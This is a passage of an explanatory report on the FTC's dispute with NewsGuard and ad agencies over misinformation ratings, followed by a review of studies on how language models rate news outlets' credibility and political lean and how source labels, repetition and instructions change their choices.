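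**The settlements.** In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding with Omnicom and Interpublic. The FTC said the agencies had used their trade associations since 2018 to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that sites carrying "misinformation" fell below it. It argued that this shared standard had stopped the agencies from competing to offer advertisers better or cheaper protection. It also said NewsGuard and GDI had used the misinformation label to cut off funding for disfavoured political views.

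The three groups settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal court in Texas approved the orders. Havas, the last of the "Big Six", agreed to a similar order after the FTC sued it in June. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026), which lasts ten years, shows what an agency can still do:

| What the agency does | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Agrees with a rival agency to avoid a news site | No |
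| Decides on its own to steer clients away from sites that a rating company calls inaccurate | No |
| Uses those ratings because a client expressly asked for them | Yes |
| Offers that client's list to another client | No |
| Avoids fraudulent content | Yes |

The FTC says Omnicom may still act on the "express and individualized direction" of a client, so NewsGuard overstates the Omnicom condition when it calls it a blacklist that prevents Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings at all. But the exception is narrow, because Omnicom can no longer offer the ratings as part of its standard service.

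The FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records in the same week as the April settlements. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, the agency told the court that the settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard". NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made things worse, because more of its potential customers now faced the same restrictions.

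### NewsGuard's lawsuit

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on February 6, 2026, in a federal court in Washington. It asked the court to block both the demand, which was still in force, and the Omnicom condition. The company's main claim is that the FTC retaliated against it for its speech. To prove this, it must show three things:

1. The Constitution protects what it was doing.
2. The FTC's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
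3. The speech caused the response.

In March the FTC refused to cancel its demand. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, assumed that some of NewsGuard's work was protected but rejected the other two points. On deterrence, he argued that every such demand costs money and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published. But the company's lawyer had told the court that NewsGuard had stopped publishing reports on domestic misinformation in advertising and now covered only foreign misinformation, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*.

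On causation, Ferguson pointed out that NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations to receive a demand. Several were advertising agencies and trade associations that don't rate news, so he argued that NewsGuard would have received one whatever it had said about conservative outlets. He added that the Omnicom order came after the demand and so couldn't have caused it.

The number of recipients is good evidence that the antitrust investigation was real. It is weaker evidence that the FTC treated NewsGuard like the other recipients, because the demands may have differed greatly in scope. When the judge asked whether any other demand was as broad as NewsGuard's, the FTC's lawyer would compare it only with the one sent to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. GDI's demand, which is also public, had 29 parts. The point about timing is correct, since a later order can't cause an earlier demand, but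 the order can still be evidence of what the agency wanted all along.

Ferguson's public remarks are NewsGuard's most direct evidence of motive. In December 2024 he said the company "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, which is a complaint about its opinions rather than competition. The FTC says such remarks only announced an enforcement priority.

Media Matters has done better in court so far. In August 2025 a different judge blocked the FTC's demand to the group, finding that it was probably retaliation, and in October an appeals court refused to lift the block. The FTC's appeal was argued in April 2026.

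Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction after the FTC withdrew its demand. A lawyer for NewsGuard told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge had found no irreparable harm, or harm that a later judgment couldn't repair (*FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, 2026). The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether the FTC retaliated, and Friedrich left NewsGuard free to ask for an injunction again.

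NewsGuard appealed at once, and a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on October 6, 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges, too, asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the company had suffered.

### Two arguments about free speech

NewsGuard's side argues that the government is punishing an opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said the government may not interfere with private speech to correct what it sees as bias. NewsGuard says the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if its scores did favour the left, so evidence about the partisan gap can't decide the case. The pressure also affects other companies. One long-standing client told NewsGuard it would not renew its contract because of "recent developments" that called for "a more cautious approach".

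The FTC's side argues that ratings can silence outlets when the companies that control advertising act on them together. In a passage quoted by Columbia Gorge News, its complaint says that organisations raised concerns about misinformation "to deprive certain sites of the digital ad revenue they needed to survive". An outlet that is legally free to publish may still close if a few buyers agree not to advertise on it.

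Both arguments could be right, because one is about the government's conduct and the other is about the agencies'. The FTC's argument depends on two claims that no court has tested at trial. The first is that the agencies made an agreement. They settled without admitting it, and a judge dismissed a similar boycott suit by X, Elon Musk's social network, the month before they settled. The second is that NewsGuard's ratings played a large part in it. NewsGuard told the FTC that it had less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools. With Comscore, a measurement company, it estimated in 2021 that $2.6 billion in advertising a year still reached sites they considered untrustworthy. Any boycott was therefore far from complete, though it could still have ruined a particular outlet.

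The remedy also goes further than the alleged offence. A ban on agreements between agencies would have dealt with collusion, but the orders also restrict an agency that acts alone. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, objected in *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the FTC had relied on partisan politicians and social media posts instead of economic studies. The best defence of the wider ban is that companies can act alike without meeting, because if they all buy the same list, they will all avoid the same sites.

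That concern applies to AI assistants too. If one assistant filters out an outlet, people can still find it through another. But if the few leading assistants all used one company's scores, one mistaken rating could remove an honest outlet from most AI answers, even if the developers had not coordinated.

### Critics of Wikipedia's source list

Wikipedia's list has drawn the same accusation of bias, although no company sells it. In 2025 Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and later became a critic, urged the site to abolish what he called source blacklists. That October, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. One of his complaints was that editors treated MSNBC as reliable but Fox News as unreliable on politics and science.

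Editors reply that they judge sources on reliability, not bias, and that anyone can reopen a decision with new evidence. They have also rejected sources on the left, deprecating Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone and rating Daily Kos generally unreliable.

These examples show that left-wing sources can be rated unreliable, but not that editors are equally strict with both sides. Because the discussions are public, critics can read every argument behind a verdict and check whether editors excused at MSNBC what they condemned at Fox, which no company's scores allow. A developer who uses the list should keep its separate verdicts for different subjects. Otherwise an assistant might discount a Fox News report on a local fire because of the network's record on elections.

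### How the dispute reached AI

AI developers came under political pressure over ratings before any rule applied to them. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, now chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft and described NewsGuard as part of a "censorship cartel". In February 2025 Cruz announced that his investigation had led Microsoft to disavow NewsGuard's media-literacy programme. A developer thinking of licensing the ratings now has to consider the political consequences as well as the ratings' accuracy.

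The first federal policy relevant to the question was the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to the versions sold to the public. These models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means that developers may not intentionally build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

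The order doesn't specify whether a credibility score is such a judgment. If an agency adopted the FTC's definition from the Omnicom case, any accuracy rating would count. On a narrower reading, only a rating that favours a political side would. Disclosure is the safest course either way. An assistant that secretly ranked conservative outlets lower would be hard to defend, while one that showed users its criteria and the reason for each low ranking would be much easier to defend. The requirement to be truthful also means an assistant can't become neutral by treating every outlet as equally reliable.

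Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 turned the order into contract terms. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents about the model, an acceptable-use policy and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask for more detail, such as system prompts and the results of bias tests. A vendor that ranks outlets should expect questions about where its ranking comes from. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

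The FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy, from July 2026, could matter to more people because the agency's authority covers products sold to the public. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives its customers if it misleads reasonable people about something that affects their choices. A developer that advertised neutral search results while quietly applying a partisan list could be deceptive under that test. One that disclosed which ratings it used to rank outlets would face much less legal risk, even if many users disliked the ratings. A policy statement has less force than a law, since it describes how an agency plans to use its powers and doesn't bind the courts.

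## What models say when asked to rate outlets

A developer can get credibility scores without licensing ratings, because a language model will usually score any outlet that appeared in its training data. Researchers have tested this with models released between late 2023 and August 2025. In the largest test, the models' scores agreed closely with each other but only moderately with professional raters' scores. Most of the models also rated left-leaning outlets more favorably than the raters did. This alone doesn't show that the models are biased, because the raters may be biased.

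### Scoring a site from its address

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) tested nine models from 2024: four from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and o1-mini), three from Meta (Llama 3.1 in three sizes) and two from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro). It compared the models' scores with Lin and colleagues' combined expert score. The comparison covered only the 7,523 sites that also appeared in a ranking of popular websites, which removed sites that had shut down.

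Researchers gave each of nine models only an outlet's domain name, such as reuters.com, and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation, or −1 if the site was unfamiliar. The models received no pages from the site, so the scores had to come from their training. All nine gave Reuters at least 0.9 and described it as well established.

The models refused more often to rate less popular sites, and only 3,077 sites (41%) got a score from all nine models. Larger models refused more often than smaller ones from the same company, which is better than guessing. When Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand, they found that the smaller models more often confused a site with another organisation or scored a site they had failed to identify.

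The site aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five models misidentified it as the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org, and scored it 0.8 or higher. A sixth, o1-mini, attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and scored it 0.7. Only three models answered that the site was unknown to them. An impostor could exploit this confusion by registering an address close to that of a trusted newspaper.

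On the sites that all nine models rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models and 0.50 between a model and the experts. No model's correlation with the experts was above 0.55. The models did not clearly do better on popular sites. Extra reasoning didn't help, since o1-mini, which OpenAI designed for complex reasoning, tied for the lowest correlation with the experts.

Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training data, much of which the companies probably share. If so, agreement among nine models is weak evidence that a score is right, because the models aren't independent. Someone could then also manipulate the scores by publishing fake reviews of news sites for future models to learn from.

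Models of this period seem to have been better at judging outlets' politics than their credibility. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to place 5,877 news sites on a seven-step scale from far left to far right, again from the address alone. The model declined to place about two-thirds of them, but its answers for the rest had a rank correlation of 0.89 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). When an assistant can identify an outlet's lean this well, that lean could easily affect the credibility score it gives.

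### Seven of nine models favoured the left

To look for political bias, Yang and Menczer used 2,683 sites whose lean other researchers had measured from the Twitter accounts of registered Democrats and Republicans. A site counted as left-leaning if Democrats shared it more, and as right-leaning if Republicans did. For each site they calculated

bias score = model's score − experts' score

and then compared the average bias scores of left-leaning and right-leaning sites. They subtracted the experts' score because experts rate left-leaning sites higher on average, so a model that simply copied the experts would otherwise look biased.

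With no political instructions, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites by a statistically significant margin, the exceptions being GPT-4 and o1-mini. Yang and Menczer report the significance of these differences but not their size. With this many sites, even a tiny difference can be significant. For example, if the sites split evenly between left and right and the bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, an average difference of 0.02 would be significant, though users would hardly notice it.

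A model can also look biased because its scores are more or less spread out than the experts' scores. Suppose the experts score one outlet 0.7 and another 0.5, while the model scores them 0.8 and 0.4. Since left-leaning sites have higher expert scores on average, this wider spread would look like liberal bias even if politics had no effect on the model's scores. A narrower spread would look like conservative bias, and could hide a real liberal bias. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning sites with the same expert score would avoid much of this problem.

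### What happens if the yardstick is wrong

Yang and Menczer acknowledge that any bias in the expert ratings may carry over into their findings. Two invented outlets show how much this could matter. The last two columns give two possibilities for how credible the outlets really are:

| | Model's score | Experts' score | True score if the experts are too hard on the right | True score if the experts are too easy on the right |
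|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlet | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right-leaning outlet | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model's tilt towards the left, measured against this column | | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

Measured against the experts, the model is 0.05 too generous to the left-leaning outlet and 0.05 too harsh on the right-leaning one, a tilt of 0.10 towards the left. If the experts are too hard on the right, the real tilt is twice as large. If they are too easy on the right, the model actually favours the right slightly. In general,

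measured tilt = model's real tilt − experts' real tilt

Conservative critics of the ratings therefore have more reason to worry about the models than the study's result suggests. If the raters lean left and the models lean further left than the raters, the two errors add up. A model that copied the raters exactly would have a measured tilt of zero, however biased the raters were. So a developer can't prove an assistant is even-handed by showing that it agrees with NewsGuard or MBFC.

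*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studies how models that process both images and text treat eight news outlets. It compares the models with MBFC and, more carefully than most studies, describes a match as "alignment with one professional standard" rather than as evidence of the truth about any outlet.

### Giving the model a party

Yang and Menczer also added a sentence to the instructions telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. In the Republican role, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites relative to the experts. In the Democratic role, all except o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones. In the Independent role, five models showed no significant bias and four still leaned left, though less than in the Democratic role.

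One sentence was therefore enough to reverse the direction of the bias. This matters for assistants that remember their users' politics or let a developer set a persona, because two people could get different verdicts on the same outlet without knowing why. However, the roles don't show what real Republicans or Democrats think, since a model playing a Republican may be reproducing a stereotype.

Of the three roles, the Independent one matched the experts best, and it also beat the default setting. Yang and Menczer then tried averaging the three roles' ratings, since Pennycook and Rand had found that the balanced ratings of real Democrats and Republicans matched fact-checkers well. The average was usually more accurate than the Democratic or Republican role alone, but hardly better than the Independent role. The average and the Independent role were each the most accurate for four models,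 and the differences between them were very small.

Averaging the roles' scores helps when their errors are in opposite directions. If the Democratic role scores a conservative outlet 0.5 and the Republican role scores it 0.7, the average is 0.6, but the Independent role would probably give about 0.6 anyway. Averaging doesn't correct errors that all the roles probably share, such as confusing aldf.com with an animal charity. Because one model plays all three roles, they draw on the same training and lack the varied knowledge of the news that hundreds of real people have.

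### Verdicts and reasons from a homepage

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites, about half of which NewsGuard considered reliable. The models labelled each site reliable or unreliable, placed it on the left-right scale and listed keywords to explain the verdict. The researchers deliberately didn't define "reliable". The models, released between May 2024 and April 2025, were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 and the French model Mistral Large 2.

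The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They agreed with NewsGuard less often about reliable sites. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. The models usually agreed with MBFC about sites of high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable. An assistant that used such verdicts as a filter would exclude many acceptable sources.

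Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that this reflects how often extremist language and misinformation appear together in training data, rather than a partisan preference. A model may therefore reject honest conservative journalism because it shares vocabulary with conspiracy sites. That explanation is plausible, but a wrongly rejected conservative outlet loses readers whatever the cause.

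The keywords seem to support this explanation. "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" were often among the reasons models gave for calling a site unreliable, while "local news" was a common reason for calling one reliable. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The finding that right-leaning keywords go with unreliable sites is also partly circular, because the researchers calculated a keyword's lean from the sites it described. If the models put more of the unreliable sites on the right, the keywords for those sites will count as right-leaning.

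Loru and colleagues also tested the models with only the outlet's web address, without its homepage. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Without the homepage, Gemini's score dropped only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The homepage therefore added little to what the models could already recall about the outlet.

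### Do the models judge or imitate?

In another experiment, Loru and colleagues compared software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 Italian adults who had no training in assessing news. The agents and the adults each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. The comparison covered 27 Italian news sites.

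The agents flagged every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also many that it considered reliable. The human participants agreed with NewsGuard no more often than chance. Of the sites that people called reliable, the agents called 77% unreliable. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked disclosure of ownership among their top three criteria, as a professional rater might, while people cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

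Loru and colleagues conclude that models imitate the results of judgment without going through the process. They call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer replaces checking. One of the researchers said in Scientific American, "Where a human judges, a model correlates." *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models complete patterns and don't form beliefs.

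The test with addresses alone is good evidence that these models relied mainly on an outlet's reputation, but much weaker evidence that models can't assess a source when given enough to judge it by. A homepage doesn't show how often an outlet is wrong or whether it corrects its mistakes, so even a careful human would have relied on reputation. The agents' two articles would rarely have included an error if the outlet gets one story in twenty wrong. The researchers also suppose that the human participants reasoned about the content, but this brought them no closer to NewsGuard's ratings than guessing would have.

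An outlet's reputation has some value because it often reflects the outlet's record, but a verdict based on reputation may stay the same when the evidence changes. A model that rates a newspaper as reliable because thousands of web pages describe it that way may still do so years after a new owner has dismissed the fact-checkers.

### Whose opinions the scores resemble

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared models with members of the public as well as with experts. They tested Mixtral 8x7B from 2023, Llama 3.3 70B from 2024 and GPT-OSS 120B from 2025 on 27 American and 20 German outlets. The expert scores were MBFC's marks for factual reporting, and the American public's came from a YouGov survey on trust in news outlets. These are the rank correlations for the American outlets:

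| | MBFC | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| MBFC | | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

With only 27 outlets, a correlation weaker than about 0.38 could easily be due to chance, so the models' scores show no clear relationship with the views of Independents or Republicans. The scores match MBFC's far more closely than they match any voter group's. Democrats and Republicans disagreed much less about outlets' political lean, and the models' lean scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 with Democrats' ratings and 0.67 to 0.70 with Republicans'.

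MBFC's marks are closer to Democrats' trust than to Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore argue that models may look left-leaning because they follow the experts, not because they have political views of their own. The figures fit that explanation, but whether the models are right to follow MBFC depends on whether its marks are accurate. If the marks are biased, the models have copied that bias.

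The models may have memorised the ratings. In explaining its own ratings, GPT-OSS mentioned MBFC 88 times and AllSides 45 times. Llama mentioned MBFC three times and Mixtral never did, although a model can reproduce a rating without naming its source. Memorisation might also help explain why these correlations are so much higher than the 0.50 in Yang and Menczer's study. The gap may also exist because they used a combined score, which partly measures lack of political bias.

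The pattern was less clear in Germany. The models' ratings again agreed with MBFC's, at 0.86 to 0.93, but the models differed in which parts of the public their ratings resembled. Mixtral's ratings were close to those of several groups, including both left-wing ones. Llama's were closer to those of the "liberal right" (0.57) than to those of the "liberal left" (0.45). A tilt found with American outlets may therefore not appear elsewhere. MBFC is also a less certain benchmark in Germany, because it designed its political scale mainly for the United States.

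Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked each model every question ten times, in English and in German and in two wordings. The wording made little difference. GPT-OSS was the least consistent, giving an answer other than its most common one about 13% of the time, compared with 2% for Mixtral. An assistant that asked GPT-OSS for a rating during each search could treat the same outlet differently from one day to the next.

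### Twenty outlets in Bangladesh

Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, repeated much of Yang and Menczer's test with nine models from 2024 and Bangladesh's 20 leading outlets. For comparison, they surveyed 32 people in journalism and media studies, most of them young. The correlations were 0.72 between models and 0.45 between models and respondents, similar to those in the American study.

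The paper also reports that six of the nine models favoured outlets aligned with the Awami League, one of the country's two main parties, giving them scores about 1.5 times as high as those of outlets aligned with the rival Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). This result is weak because it relies on the models' own labels for each outlet's alignment. The respondents classified 19 of the 20 outlets as independent and none as BNP-aligned, and the share of labels that differed from theirs ranged from 10% to 80% across the models. The result shows that models gave lower scores to outlets they associated with the BNP, but not that those outlets support the party or deserve better scores.

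The survey isn't a strong measure of credibility either. Two outlets received a perfect score of 1.0, and some scores may reflect only a handful of people's answers, because the average left out anyone who didn't know the outlet. Prama and Islam's study is better evidence of the shortage of benchmarks for checking models in many countries than of a bias towards one party.

### Newer models

All these results come from models that companies have since replaced. Yang and Menczer warned that more capable models might not rate sources better, and one later comparison supports this warning. Researchers had models write background checks on news outlets for *MEDIAREF*, and the reports from GPT-5 mini (August 2025) were less relevant, less informative and harder to verify than those from the older GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. But that result covers one small model on one task, so it is weak evidence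 about the strongest models of 2026.

*NewsBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 on 3,135 news prompts, but it graded the sources behind their answers instead of asking them to rate outlets. Claude had the highest average source quality, at 81.5, yet 41% of its responses contained at least one false claim. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 for source quality, but 91% of its responses passed the accuracy check. A model that chooses good outlets can therefore still give false answers if it misreports them or adds claims of its own.

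Repeating Yang and Menczer's test on current models, with and without web search, would show whether looking up an outlet's record improves the scores and reduces the tilt. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) asked models directly which of two sources had the higher journalistic standards. In both tests, a model's answers about outlets may not match how it treats their articles.

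## What models do when the source label changes

A model's assessment of an outlet matters to users mainly when it affects which articles the model picks or treats as accurate. Researchers test this by giving a model the same text under different source names. In most experiments, the name changed the model's choices, and general instructions to ignore it often failed. With real news, most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. That isn't necessarily bias, because an outlet's name can be good evidence about a claim the model can't check.

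### Why researchers swap labels

If an assistant keeps choosing Reuters articles over Breitbart articles, the Reuters articles may simply be better. A label swap tests whether the names matter by exchanging them and keeping the text fixed. For example, a model might choose article X over article Y 80% of the time when X is labeled Reuters and Y is labeled Breitbart, but only 60% of the time when the labels are exchanged. Only the labels changed, so they account for the 20-point difference. The model still chooses X more often under either label, which suggests that it also prefers X's text.

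Models may also favour whichever article comes first, so researchers show each pair in both orders. In real articles, the writing style or a reporter's name can reveal the true outlet. Invented articles avoid this problem but are less like what an assistant finds in a search.

### The same news under 60 outlet names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) tested twelve models from six providers on both invented and real articles. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Microsoft's Phi-4 and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

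The researchers first had ChatGPT write 25 pairs of short news stories, each pair with the same content but different wording. They labelled the stories with the names of 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, the centre and the right, and asked each model which story in a pair it would publish "based on journalistic standards". Every outlet was compared with every other outlet equally often, and its preference percentage was the share of comparisons in which the model chose its story.

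A model that ignored the labels would choose each outlet about 50% of the time, so the standard deviation of the percentages would be near 0. A model that ranked all 60 outlets and always chose the higher one would have a standard deviation of about 29. The standard deviation was 18 for GPT-4.1 mini, 20 for Phi-4 and 21 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The labels had a large effect on these models, though they didn't determine every choice.

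Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and the models with strong preferences ranked the outlets similarly. Training after the initial stage also affected the strength of preferences. The standard deviation was 19 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 4 for a DeepSeek version built from the same base model.

The form of a source's name could affect a model's choice as much as the outlet itself. GPT-4.1 nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by inventing a name that a model mistakes for a trusted one.

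### Real coverage of 3,855 events

AllSides publishes collections of articles about the same event from the left, the centre and the right. Khan and colleagues gave each model the three articles for each of 3,855 events, in varying order, and asked it to choose one. They ran six versions of the test:

| Condition | What the model saw | What most of the larger models did |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | Titles and text only | Chose right-leaning articles less often |
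| Source shown | The real outlet names as well | Favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets more strongly |
| Three label swaps | Names exchanged between two of the three political groups | Followed the names, so right-leaning articles did better under left-leaning or centrist names |
| Instruction not to be biased | The real names and a warning about preconceptions | Changed little, and sometimes favoured the left and centre more |

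The label swaps are the most important result. The models chose many right-leaning articles once these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so the writing or viewpoint can't fully explain why the models had passed over them before. Some of the difference came from the text, since it also appeared when the outlet names were hidden. That part could reflect political bias or a real difference in quality, and the experiment can't separate the two. The smallest models made similar choices whatever the label.

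Two features of the test may make the effect look larger than it would be in an assistant. The instructions described a good article as "unbiased", which could lead a model to factor in the outlet's reputation for bias. The models also had to choose a single article, with settings that removed random variation, so if two articles are almost equal, a slight preference for one name can decide the outcome every time. An assistant that cites several sources doesn't have to make an all-or-nothing choice.

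Khan and colleagues also found that the preferred outlets don't appear more often near the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of training text. Fox News appears near it often but ranks low, while CNN and the BBC appear near it less often and rank high. These counts don't separate praise from criticism, so the models may still have learned their preferences from what people write about the outlets.

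### Telling a model to ignore the source

The instruction that failed in the AllSides test began, "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources", and told the model to judge only the quality of the article.

A similar instruction worked much better in *Brand-as-Memory*, which showed models screenshots of well-sourced and poorly sourced versions of the same articles under the mastheads of eight outlets. In the main model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the masthead affected the credibility verdict about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. A poorly sourced article under a highly rated masthead got a score equivalent to an 83% chance of "yes, credible", compared with 27% for a well-sourced article under a low-rated masthead. Adding one sentence that told the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the masthead's advantage by 89%.

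Models in that experiment had to say whether this was a credible "news source", so a model that relied on the outlet's name was partly doing what it was asked. The two versions of each article also differed clearly in their sourcing, so the model had something besides the name to judge by. The AllSides articles were all published news coverage, and the differences between them were probably harder to see. That may be why the instruction worked in one study and failed in the other.

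Instructions seem to work better when they tell a model what to use instead of what to ignore. Khan and colleagues also had models choose between Amazon sellers. When they told GPT-4.1 nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast when models chose between products from favoured and disfavoured retailers. Telling five models that a retailer's web address had nothing to do with the price changed their choices by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the disfavoured retailer was usually cheap made them choose the favoured one less often, by 7 to 23 points. The equivalent for news would be to tell a model that conservative outlets are usually accurate, which would replace one prejudgment with another.

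Giving the models the missing fact worked better. When Song and colleagues added the same price to both products, all five models chose the favoured retailer less often, by 3 to 28 points. An assistant could look for the document or data behind a news report, so it has less need to guess from the outlet's name.

### Which kinds of source win a conflict

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied models' preferences for different types of source. They invented both the sources and the facts to avoid the political associations of real outlet names. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places, organisations and other subjects. The four types of source were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names such as @GrantedMortal7505.

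A model saw two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and had to choose between answer A and answer B. Schuster and colleagues measured how far the labels moved its choice:

source preference = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute table A to a civil registry and table B to a social media user, and the probability of A rises to 70%. The preference for the registry is 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the model's initial leaning towards A would count as trust in the government.

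In the models' combined ranking, government agencies came first, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models preferred a table with a source to one without, and favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

Both versions were equally plausible, so the correct response would have been that the tables didn't settle the question. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it a low probability, which was 0.2% for one version of OLMo 2. The ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models, so the ranking wasn't simply a result of forcing them to choose.

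### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues next set a government agency against social media users and presented the users' version in three ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in source preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 |

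All 13 models switched to the social media version in the first two cases but stayed with the government's in the third. This is almost the reverse of what the evidence justifies. A second user might be an independent witness, but naming one made little difference unless the table appeared twice. Repeating the first user's table adds no evidence, yet it overturned the models' preference for the government.

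An instruction that "simple repetition" shouldn't influence the choice weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order of sources. Schuster and colleagues had more success with training. They used the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and kept an unchanged copy of it as a "teacher". The version in training, the "student", learned to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D(no repetition) + 0.8 × D(repetition)

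Each D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from those the teacher gives when nothing repeats. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if showing a table twice changes its answer.

The researchers trained the student model on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also told it to consider the sources' credibility. When they paired a government table with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a 79.2% reduction. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. When the repeated table came from a social media user, the effect fell by 78.3%.

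The experiment is good evidence that developers can reduce a model's sensitivity to repetition without making it ignore sources. However, it used one small model and identical tables, which ordinary software could have removed as duplicates. News outlets that copy a story often change the wording. The training also preserves whatever source preferences the model already had, including any political ones.

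*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested repetition with news reports. The table shows how often four models accepted a claim:

| Model | One report | Three copies under different outlet names | The same copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

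Three copies of one report provide about as much evidence as the report alone, so the last column should match the first. The note had little effect on Llama and Phi-4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim, although it had accepted 64% of them from a single report. An assistant that behaved this way could reject a true story because several newspapers had printed the same agency report.

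Rewording the three copies so that they differed raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the claims to 100%. Well-known source names could lower acceptance, which fell from 76% to 50% when identical copies carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, perhaps because three competitors rarely publish identical text.

### Naming the author's nationality

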